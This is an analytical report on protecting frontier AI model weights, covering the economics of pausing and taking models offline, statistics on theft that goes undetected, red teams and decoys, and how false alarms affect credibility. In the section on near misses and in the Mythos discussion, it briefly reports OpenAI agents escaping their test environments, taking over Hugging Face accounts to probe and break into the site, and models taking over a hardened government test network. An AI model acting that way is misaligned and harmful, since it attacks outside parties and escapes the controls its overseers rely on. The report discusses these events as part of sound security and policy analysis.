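Stopping a training run helps most when tests on an early copy are alarming and the finished model would be much more capable. The developer can continue later from the last saved copy, so it loses time but little work. If a run costs $100 million over 100 days, each day paused wastes up to $1 million, and less if the chips can do something else. But the saved copies still need protection, and the latest may already be dangerous.

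Cutting access is usually the fastest measure, since a developer can withdraw permissions in hours. It works well against careless or dishonest employees and stolen accounts. Safety researchers should be among the last to lose access, because the developer still needs their results.

Delaying the release of a closed model improves security only indirectly, because customers never receive the weights. Until release, the developer can keep the weights on fewer servers and send less data out of its network, and rivals cannot train on the model's answers. If the developer postpones the launch and changes nothing else, a thief inside its network can still take the model.

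Only the offline option comes close to replacing the missing security. Suppose the hazard is 0.3 per year and the developer needs one week to move every copy of the weights to guarded machines with no outside connection. If those machines are secure, the chance of theft is about 0.6%, compared with 20% over a nine-month upgrade. But the developer has to find every copy, including old saved versions and any held by partners, and it cannot recover copies already stolen.

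The difficulty is keeping the model offline for long enough. Two weeks offline would rarely change a company's position, but nine months could erase its entire lead, since even the leading companies are probably only a few months ahead. A longer upgrade makes this stopgap more damaging to the company and puts more pressure on managers to end it early. A short upgrade time is therefore valuable even to a developer that is willing to take its model offline.

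OpenAI's August halt applied only to work that did not meet the new requirements. Teams that met them could presumably carry on, and the others had a strong reason to catch up. This disrupts less work than taking the model away from everyone. But the weights stay in use, so they are protected only as well as the new requirements protect them, and the halt could do nothing about a theft before 7 August.

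A company that takes a model offline loses less if it has already prepared a place where a small team can still run it. Anthropic has said that it may eventually have to restrict weights to networks with no outside connection, and that its limits on outgoing data are helping it prepare. The pilot sites Nevo proposes could also be used this way. IFP similarly recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies help to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. If a model turned out to be dangerous before such a site was ready, its developer would have to choose between locking the weights away unused and running them under its existing security.

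## Judging past security when thefts may go undetected

Whether a nine-month upgrade is fast enough depends on how likely a theft is under a developer's current security. Managers may underestimate that likelihood if they judge it by their company's own record, which in most cases contains no known theft of weights. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed.

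### How much silence lowers the estimate

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has already stolen its weights, and a 30% chance that it would have noticed a theft. Among 100 developers in this position, 20 would have lost their weights, and six of those would know it. The other 94 would have noticed nothing, but 14 of them, or about 15%, would have lost their weights. Noticing no theft therefore lowers the developer's estimate only from 20% to about 15%.

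If *p* is the chance of compromise before considering the silence and *d* is the chance of noticing one, the general formula is:

**chance of compromise after silence = *p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d*)**

| Chance of noticing | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6% | 15% | 41% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9.1% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

The starting figure can be high even if each attack is unlikely to work. The feasibility scores that RAND collected from experts are for a single operation, but the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 11 attempts succeeds is 20%.

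Going longer without detecting a theft is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because a monitoring system that missed a theft in the first year will probably miss it again for the same reason. If each yearly search instead had an independent 30% chance of finding an old compromise, five searches that found nothing would lower a 20% probability of compromise to about 4%. Someone may also have stolen a newer model during those years.

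### What detected attacks leave out

Known attacks on other companies are also an incomplete guide, because victims never discover some attacks and keep others secret. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. It concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are. Outsiders cannot check what these experts know, so the size of the underestimate is uncertain.

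The security company Mandiant publishes yearly figures on dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside a system before being detected. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for intrusions investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got jobs at the victim company. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives attackers continuing access, had an average dwell time of 393 days.

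The 14-day figure is a poor guide to the theft of weights because it includes ransomware, whose operators want the victim to know. They announced themselves in 44% of those cases. A spy copying a model would not, so the 122-day median is the better comparison. If companies discover intruders at a steady rate with that median, a company has a 16% chance of finding an intruder within 30 days. A month without finding one then lowers an estimated 20% chance of an intrusion to about 17%.

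These figures cover only intrusions that someone found and Mandiant investigated. They exclude intruders who were never found, so the true dwell times are probably longer. But companies might call in outside investigators mainly for the worst cases, which would push the figures up.

The victims' own staff found the first evidence in 52% of the cases. In the rest, an outside organisation or the attackers told them. Nobody knows what share of intrusions victims never discover, but if it is 40%, companies find about 31% of all intrusions themselves, close to the 30% in the example.

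### Breaches that came to light late

In the best-documented late discovery of a theft at an AI developer, a Google software engineer began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022, according to the indictment in *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024). He pasted text into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He continued until May 2023 and took more than 500 files. Later, while he was in China promoting his own start-up, he had a colleague scan his badge at the office so he would seem to be working there.

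Google first questioned Ding in December 2023, after it detected him uploading more files. He said he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Google had been logging its employees' file transfers, so it probably had the evidence long before it searched.

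The files described chips and data-centre software, not model weights. Prosecutors presented evidence at the trial that Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the verdict in August. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* explains that the judge thought prosecutors had not proved Ding knew he would be helping China's government. His seven convictions for trade-secret theft stood, and the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The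 account of how Google discovered the uploads comes from the indictment, so it is less firmly established than the theft itself.

A company may also know about a breach long before the public does. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI told its employees that April but did not tell the FBI, and the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the New York Times. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Executives kept the breach private because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. For about 15 months, anyone judging OpenAI's security by its public record would have missed a breach that the company knew about.

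Heavy legitimate use can also hide a theft. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to a developer's public models from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR normally used the models so much that the extra traffic did not stand out, and it had set no spending limit on the key. The attackers never had the weights, but someone copying weights slowly over a busy network could similarly go unnoticed.

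Nobody has publicly reported a theft of frontier weights that was discovered late. The cases above show that an AI company can miss a theft for more than a year, but there are too few of them to estimate how often this happens.

### Near misses that look like successes

Even when a company notices a warning, it may draw the wrong conclusion. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft to save time. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused a problem after launch, and the mission survived only because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. The manager made the same decisions in all three, but participants rated the lucky manager about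 as highly as the one whose mission had no problem, and well above the one whose mission failed.

In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a possible storm or stop and protect the rover. Everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage, but those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to keep driving, because the earlier luck made the risk feel smaller.

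Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found, in a 2012 paper, that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Managers may therefore do less after reading in a security report that "the intruder did not reach the weights" than after reading that "the intruder was one password away from the weights", even if both are true.

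OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits this pattern. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that they were escaping their test environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher later found that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and used them to probe the site, though he found no evidence that they got in at that time. OpenAI said that it had already disclosed the May event, and it has acknowledged that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

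The case does not prove that anyone at OpenAI reasoned like the participants in the experiments. Staff may not have seen the signs, and no one has published how many similar signs led to nothing. A near miss can also be good news if a control stopped the intruder as planned, but it is a mistake to credit security for an escape that depended on luck.

### The hot stove effect

Bad experiences can also mislead a company. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and James March named the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

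The evidence came from computer simulations in which a learner chose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one, and moved towards whichever had worked better. Learners tended to give up the risky option even when it was just as good on average. Those who had bad luck with it early stopped trying it and never discovered their mistake, while those who had good luck kept trying it, so later results corrected their optimism.

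Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook found a similar effect in people in 2004. Participants in a computer game chose which kinds of beans to eat and learned whether a bean was good or bad only if they ate it. They became better at recognising the bad beans than the good ones, because they kept avoiding some good beans they wrongly believed were bad. The difference disappeared when the game showed the value of every bean, whether or not participants ate it.

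Suppose a new interface that stops staff from copying weights would work well for 70% of a company's teams. If the company tries it with one team and drops it for good after a bad result, the company has a 30% chance of rejecting a useful tool. If it tries a second team before giving up, the chance falls to 9%, assuming the two results are independent. The first trial may also go unusually badly because nobody has learned to use the tool yet.

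The same effect can make security too strict. A company that suffers a leak after giving outside researchers access to a model may ban such access permanently. It then never learns whether a small change, such as requiring the researchers to work on its own machines, would have prevented the leak.

### Why excess security stays hidden too

The costs of security are easier to see than a theft, which pushes a company towards too little protection. But a prevented theft is just as hard to see, so a company with far more security than it needs also sees nothing happen and has no obvious reason to cut back.

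A year with no noticed theft is only weak evidence of good security. The low, middle and high security levels compared earlier have yearly chances of theft of 40%, 15% and 3%. If the company notices 30% of thefts, the chance of a year with no noticed theft is 88%, 95.5% and 99.1% respectively. Someone who thought a company's security was equally likely to be low or high should raise the chance that it was high only from 50% to 53% after one such year. Reaching 90% would take about 19 such years in a row, or five if the company noticed every theft.

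Managers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same clean record, though it gives little support to either. One may decide that nobody is attacking and that the company can relax its security, while another may decide that the protection works and must stay.

These errors do not necessarily cancel out, because they affect different measures. A company could end up with too little security where it inconveniences researchers, while overspending on measures that run in the background. Researchers complain about a slow approval process, so managers have a reason to reconsider it, even if it stops thieves. Hardly anyone complains about an expensive background measure, so it can stay in place for years without doing any good.

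### Tests that show whether security works

A company can get better evidence by staging attacks that it can observe. A red team, a group of hackers who attack a system with the owner's permission, can measure how far an attacker gets and whether anyone notices. Mandiant recommends timing how long the security staff take to detect and respond. Those staff should not know that a test is under way, or the result won't mean much.

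A red team can also provide an estimate of the chance of noticing a theft, which the silence formula requires. If staff detect three of its ten attacks, the best estimate is 30%, but with so few attempts the true figure could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. If the starting estimate of the chance of compromise is 20%, silence then lowers it to between 8% and 19%. More attacks would narrow the range.

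The main limit on red-teaming is money. By RAND's definitions, a standard operation by a leading state involves about 100 people working for a year, or 1,200 person-months. Five testers working for a month provide less than half a per cent of that, so their failure is evidence only about weaker attackers. Even a well-funded team usually cannot bribe employees, threaten their families or tamper with chips at a supplier's factory, all of which a state might do. A red team's success is more informative, because if five people can reach the weights in a month, a state can too.

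#### Decoys and searches for intruders

A company can also plant decoys, such as a false weight file or a password that nobody has a reason to use. Anyone who uses one is either doing so by mistake or looking for something to steal. If decoys would expose half of the thieves that ordinary monitoring misses, the chance of noticing a theft rises from 30% to 65%, and a lack of alerts then lowers the 20% estimate to about 8%. Decoys are cheap and interfere little with ordinary work. They work less well against an insider who knows which files are real, or an intruder who goes straight to the right server. The company should also have its red team trigger the decoys occasionally to check that a lack of alerts doesn't mean they are broken.

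A compromise assessment searches for intruders who are already inside, whereas a red team tests whether someone could get in. If an assessment would find 60% of the compromises that ordinary monitoring missed, a clean result lowers the estimated probability of an undetected compromise from 15% to about 6.5%.

The assessment is limited to the evidence that survives. Many companies keep logs for 90 days. If they discover an intruder 393 days after the break-in, they have lost the records of the first 303 days, including how the intruder got in. Some attackers also erase logs. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points out that network devices such as routers often have little storage and cannot run normal security software, so investigators may find too little evidence to confirm that an attacker was there. Google could trace Ding's uploads from more than a year earlier because it still had his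 network history. Mandiant advises companies to copy logs immediately to a central store and keep them for much longer than 90 days.

An assessment also has to cover suppliers. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, discovered a breach on 6 October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that attackers reached the company's development machines later that month through a cloud provider that hosted those machines. A search of Fireworks' own offices and accounts could not have ruled out a weakness at the provider.

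#### Outside audits and shared incidents

Outside auditors check whether the controls a company describes exist and whether staff follow them. They can find forgotten exceptions, old copies of weights and accounts that should have expired, and they have less reason than the security team to overlook them. But the company usually chooses and pays its auditors, and they see the system at one moment. A company can also pass every check and still be open to an attack that the checklist omits. An audit is good evidence that a company has the measures it claims, but not that those measures would stop a particular attacker.

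Incident sharing helps because serious breaches are rare at any one company. If each developer has a 5% chance a year of noticing a serious breach, a developer that relies on its own breaches will have a case to study about once every 20 years, while ten developers that share everything will have one about every two years. They could also share near misses, which are more common. American aviation has a system for this. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA instead of the regulator and receive some protection from penalties for unintentional violations.

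AI developers have strong reasons not to share reports of security incidents, since a report could help competitors, alarm customers or lead to a lawsuit. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at Anthropic in March and April 2026, including one in which the company accidentally exposed source code to the public. Outsiders can see such lapses without the company's cooperation, but a company can keep a quiet intrusion, like the one at OpenAI in 2023, private for as long as it wishes. Companies also cannot report thefts they haven't noticed, so ten companies that all miss the same kind of theft could falsely reassure one another.

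#### Testing for too much security

The same methods can help identify wasteful controls. A company can build a test copy of its network with a dummy file in place of the weights, remove one control and let the red team attack again. If the attackers get no further than before in many attempts, the control may not be worth its cost. The company can't run this test in real operations without reducing the protection of the real weights.

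When several controls protect the same thing, a red team needs many attempts to show reliably whether one of them is needed. Suppose two independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, so that 1% get through both and 10% get through one alone. If the company removes one layer and the red team attacks ten times, there is a 35% chance that every attack fails. The company could then discard a layer that had been reducing successful attacks by 90%. With 50 attempts, the chance that every attack fails falls to about 0.5%.

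## Raising an alarm without losing credibility

A developer usually has to rely on a few imperfect tests to judge whether a model is dangerous. If it tightens security after every worrying result, most of its precautions will prove unnecessary. Staff, directors and officials may then take the next warning less seriously, even if that one is correct.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

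| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test raises an alarm | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| The test raises no alarm | 5 | 760 | 765 |

Of the 235 alarms, 190 are false, or about 81%. This is mainly because dangerous models are rare, with 19 harmless models for every dangerous one.

A better test that wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless models would reduce the share of false alarms to about half. The developer could instead keep the original test, run a second, independent test of the same quality on every flagged model, and act only if both raised an alarm. That would lower the false share to 48%, but the number of dangerous models missed would rise from 5 to about 10.

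Acting on the alarms can still be worthwhile. If extra security costs 50 units per model and prevents 1,000 units of harm from each dangerous one, acting on all 235 alarms, 45 of which are correct, costs 11,750 units and prevents 45,000 units of harm.

A precaution is generally worth taking when the chance of danger is greater than its cost divided by the loss it prevents. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

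### Whether false alarms reduce the response

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in laboratory experiments published in 1984. He began with a simple threat, then added situations in which participants also had to protect themselves or carry out other tasks. He reported strong and reliable false-alarm effects. But he deliberately used intense threats to reduce the influence of individual differences, and milder warnings may have weaker effects. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), which also summarizes later work, concludes that people become less likely to act in advance on hazards that produce many false alarms.

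Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington State where an emergency siren repeatedly went off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, but no residents came.

The largest body of evidence concerns tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They did not observe who took shelter, so other differences between the areas could explain part of the result.

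Forecasters who want fewer false alarms have to accept more missed tornadoes. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and a weather forecaster there says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that he has no doubt this led to deaths in 2011. The National Weather Service has since reduced the share of its warnings that are false, but it also detects a smaller share of tornadoes and gives people less notice.

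#### An experiment with salt and ice

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied the number of false alarms directly. Students played road managers who had to decide on 60 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted frost cost $5,000, so they should have salted whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer program recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of frost, depending on the group. The share of its recommendations that were false alarms ranged from 68% at the lowest threshold to 53% at the highest.

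The students who received the most false alarms made the worst decisions. But lowering the false-alarm rate from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to students' decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. In the group with the fewest false alarms, students' choices matched the advice no more often than they would have by chance, perhaps because the program missed more frosts. Even in that group, more than half of the recommendations were false alarms, so the experiment tested only a narrow range of false-alarm rates. The students also risked only a small cash prize.

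#### Two surveys that disagree

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, and Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed people about what they did when a real tornado threatened them. Both studies compared the answers with the actual record of false alarms in each person's county and with that person's impression of the record, but they reached different results.

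| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 people interviewed by telephone after 17 weather events | 4,162 people in the southeastern US who answered online |
| Behaviour studied | Response to an event in the past month | Remembered response to a past tornado |
| County had more false alarms | Less protective action | No detectable effect |
| Person believed there were more false alarms | No detectable effect | More protective action |

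The effect in the telephone survey was moderate. Residents of a county whose share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher than another's had about 18% lower odds of taking protective action. If half the residents would otherwise have acted, about 45% would act with the higher share of false alarms.

People in both surveys had little idea how often warnings had been false. Lim and colleagues' participants estimated on average that 39% were false, when the true average for their counties was about 87%. People may still respond to their experience of false alarms without counting them, which could explain how the actual rate affected behaviour in one survey while people's impressions of it did not.

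Several differences could account for the conflict:

- **Memory.** People who recall a tornado from years ago may remember acting more sensibly than they did.
- **Direction of cause.** Someone who takes shelter and then sees no tornado may remember the false alarm better than someone who stayed on the sofa. Acting on warnings would then raise a person's estimate of false alarms.
- **Little variation.** For about 30% of the online participants, every tornado warning in their county over five years had been false. With so many counties near the maximum, an effect would be harder to detect.
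- **Few counties.** The 17 events in the telephone survey provided at most 17 county records, so a few unusual places could have produced the result. Only 11% of the people sampled took part, and 31% of them were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' populations.

Together, the studies indicate that a moderate cry-wolf effect is likely when false alarms are very common. They offer little evidence that one unnecessary precaution will ruin the credibility of the person who gave the warning. In the online survey, 58% of participants said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, although 38% said they would second-guess them.

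### From tornado warnings to AI models

Responding to an AI warning takes much more effort than responding to a tornado warning. A family can take shelter within an hour. Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude when the tornado did not come. Researchers who have worked under strict security for six months may be less grateful if their model turns out to be harmless.

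A company's board may also hear only a few serious alarms about models in five years, while the counties in the online survey had about a dozen tornado warnings each in that time. The board would therefore have less practice judging alarms, and each false one could reduce its trust more. People also soon learn whether a tornado warning was right, but they may never learn how dangerous a particular model was.

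Staff, boards and governments can respond differently when they stop believing security warnings. Staff generally have to follow a security rule they doubt, but they can look for ways around it. A board can ask to see the test results before it approves more spending. A government often can't check a company's claim itself and hears similar claims from several companies. It may also suspect their motives, because a company that warns about its model also advertises how capable the model is.

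#### Wrong predictions and unneeded precautions

People already distinguish between kinds of false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked participants to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, such as a mistaken sighting or a lie.

A developer should make the same distinction. If a model proves harmless, a developer that said it was dangerous made a wrong prediction, but one that gave it a 19% chance of being dangerous was not necessarily wrong in its estimate or its precaution. The Los Alamos alarm was a mistake of fact, since the missing disks had never existed.

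Only a series of alarms can show whether the stated probabilities are too high. If each alarm has a 19% chance of being correct, five in a row will all be false about 35% of the time, and ten in a row about 12% of the time. A board that loses faith after five false alarms may therefore be abandoning a sound test.

#### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the best-known early case of an AI precaution that critics regard as a false alarm. In February 2019 the company announced a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but published only a version about a twelfth of its size, citing worries about malicious uses such as misleading news articles and spam. It called the decision an experiment. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

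Headlines reduced OpenAI's reasons for withholding the model to "too dangerous to release". Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and making independent study harder. The precaution was also of limited use in keeping such a model from the public. In August, two young researchers published their own version, which they built using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

The absence of known misuse does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to delay the full release of GPT-2. OpenAI had warned that misuse was possible, and it released the model in steps over nine months as it learned more. But it did not say how likely harm was or what result would end the restrictions, so outsiders could not tell whether later events had confirmed or contradicted its concerns. People who doubt AI companies' warnings still cite GPT-2, though nobody seems to have measured whether the episode made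 anyone less willing to act on a later warning.

#### Mythos in 2026

The warnings about Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 rested on much stronger evidence of the model's capabilities, and governments reacted. IFP reports that within days the White House had set up an interagency task force, and that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting.

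How much officials learned from the alarm in April depends on whether Mythos was a sudden jump in ability. If it continued a long trend, as Meserole argues, they learned little that they could not have expected from earlier warnings.

IFP suggests that the government responded slowly to those warnings because CAISI, its main centre for testing advanced AI, was underfunded. This is a simpler explanation than a cry-wolf effect. CAISI had a budget of about $15 million, while IFP estimated that it needed at least $84 million to do the work the administration had assigned to it. IFP was arguing for that money, so it had a reason to emphasise funding, but it gives no sign that officials had ignored the warnings because previous ones had proved false.

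Later events support the claim that models had become much better at hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and newer models later took over the AI Security Institute's hardened test network. These events do not show how much harm Mythos would have done if it had been freely available. If Mythos never causes a disaster, some people will call the warnings false, but restricted access may be part of the reason no disaster happened. A fair judgement of the warnings has to separate the claim that the model was capable, which testers can check, from the claim that wide release would have led to serious harm.

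### Ways to communicate a precaution

A developer can choose its words so that an unnecessary precaution does not look like a failed prediction. The evidence for four common remedies differs greatly in quality.

| Remedy | What a developer might say | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "There is about a 20% chance that this model is dangerous." | Controlled experiments with students |
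| Provisional label | "We will treat it as dangerous until we finish testing." | Indirect, from how people define false alarms |
| Published reasons | "It completed 12 of our 20 attack tasks." | Mixed results in the laboratory |
| Prompt stand-down | "It passed the remaining tests, so the extra rules end today." | Almost none about later responses |

**Stated probabilities** have the best support. When the program in the salting experiment recommended salt at a 20% chance of frost, students who saw only its advice made decisions with an average expected cost of $1,050 a night. Those who also saw the chance of frost followed the advice more often and averaged $991, compared with $920 for perfect decisions. Raising the threshold to 30% without showing the probability lowered the cost only to $1,033, a difference that could have been due to chance.

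People can also underreact to a low probability. In an earlier experiment with the same task, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast or simple advice. The 19% chance of danger after an AI test alarm is in this range. A developer should therefore state the probability along with what it recommends and how much harm the precaution could prevent.

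OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra was a provisional label, as was Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. No experiment described here tests such labels. They seem sensible because many people accept that a reasonable warning can prove unnecessary, although how people defined a false alarm did not significantly predict whether they took protective action. A company that keeps saying it "cannot rule out" a danger, without giving a probability or a date for its next finding, may still lose people's attention.

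**Published reasons** may help only if people can check them. In another version of the salting task, explaining the arithmetic behind the advice, or its long-run benefit, made no difference to students' trust or the overall quality of their decisions. In laboratory experiments with alarm systems, many participants ignored alarms when no more than half were valid, but this happened much less when they could check whether each alarm was real. For AI, this favours releasing test results rather than a general statement that safety comes first, which an audience can't check. If the details would help attackers, an outside body could repeat the test instead.

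**A prompt stand-down** saves money by ending unneeded restrictions, but its effect on credibility is mostly a guess. American forecasters do not formally tell the public when a tornado warning has proved false, so the surveys can't show whether doing so would help. After officials in Hawaii mistakenly warned of a ballistic missile in 2018, many people stayed anxious for days after learning that there was no threat, according to UC Irvine (2019). The research did not measure whether people would respond to another alert, but it suggests that an all-clear may not immediately undo an alarm's effects.

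These remedies work best together. A developer might say that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, publish the test result behind that figure, restrict access for six weeks and name the test the model must pass for the restrictions to end. If the model passes and the developer lifts the restrictions, people can see that the developer did what it said it would.

### How a credibility cost moves the threshold

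A false alarm that weakens later warnings does harm beyond the cost of the precaution. Suppose again that a precaution costs 50 units and would prevent 1,000 units of harm from a dangerous model. If a false alarm would not weaken later warnings, the developer should act when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%.

Suppose that a false alarm makes people five percentage points less likely to act on a later warning, and that one later warning will be correct. Acting on the correct warning would save 950 units, net of the precaution, so the false alarm adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 950, or about 48 units.

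Missing a dangerous model can damage credibility too. Lim and colleagues cite work by Ripberger and others, who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond. Including both effects gives:

**alarm threshold = (cost of precaution + credibility cost of a false alarm) ÷ (loss prevented + credibility cost of a miss + credibility cost of a false alarm)**

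| Credibility cost of a false alarm | Threshold if a miss has no credibility cost | Threshold if a miss costs 1,000 units of credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 21% | 11% |

With a 19% chance of danger after a test alarm, the developer should act in every case except the one where a false alarm does 200 units of damage to credibility and a miss does none. If misses do no damage, the developer should not act once each false alarm does more than about 175 units. To do that much damage in this example, a false alarm would have to make people about 18 percentage points less likely to act on the later warning. The tornado studies do not suggest that a single false alarm has so large an effect, but a board that hears very few alarms could react more strongly.

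Roulston and Smith modelled the same problem by assuming that people comply less as the share of false alarms rises. When a precaution cost 1% of the possible loss, the simple rule was to warn at a 1% chance. If people were mildly intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts were common, the best threshold rose to about 30%, and using it cut average costs by more than half. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant, changing the threshold saved less than 5%. AI developers may be closer to the second case, since dangerous models are rare and tests seldom give near certainty. Roulston and Smith warned that researchers know little about how false alarms actually affect compliance.

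The threshold can differ between audiences. A developer needs its staff to cooperate when it limits access to its own weights, but it doesn't need to persuade the public or a government, so it can tighten access when the chance of danger is still fairly low. It can wait for stronger evidence before asking banks or government agencies to take expensive emergency measures. Waiting is reasonable only if those organisations would still have time to act, so a developer that expects them to need months should warn them earlier and tell them how probable the danger is.

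## Writing the default and the terms for lowering it

People are more likely to trust a developer's precautions if the developer has written down beforehand how it will respond to each possible test result. A usable rule has four parts: the security level at which a model starts, who must prove what, the evidence that raises or lowers the level, and the review dates. Developers and governments have written much more about raising security than about lowering it.

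The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose tests show that 60 of 100 new models are safe and 10 are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 30. If people who want stronger security must prove that a model is dangerous, 10 models get stronger security. If people who want weaker security must prove that a model is safe, 40 models get stronger security. As models approach a dangerous level of ability, tests are inconclusive for more of them, so the burden of proof decides more cases.

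RAND suggests that developers might apply security measures "by default" to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed. Anyone who wants weaker security would then have to justify it. A developer that follows this suggestion still has to decide how risky a model must look for the default to apply, who makes that judgement and what ends the default.

### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection. The important threshold for Claude Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model at that threshold needed ASL-3 protection. All of Anthropic's models already had to meet ASL-2, which was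 meant to stop most opportunistic thieves.

To keep a notably more capable model at ASL-2, staff had to make a convincing case that it was unlikely to reach the threshold. They had to:

- identify the most likely ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe
- test versions without safety training, on the assumption that someone might steal the weights
- try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get useful results
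- forecast how far more training and better techniques would improve those results

Ideally, this would take about a month. If staff could not make the case, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, were responsible for the decision. Before releasing the model, they had to share their decision to do so with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy.

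This rule put the burden of proof on people who wanted weaker security, but it left the starting level low. A new model could stay at ASL-2 until testing failed to clear it, and a thief could steal it in the meantime. Anthropic reduced this risk for Opus 4 by deciding to prepare ASL-3 before it knew the test results.

#### What the tests showed

Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold, although the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better on several such tasks, including some about acquiring viruses. Anthropic also reported that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a companion model, improved less and did not come close to the level of concern, so Anthropic kept it at ASL-2.

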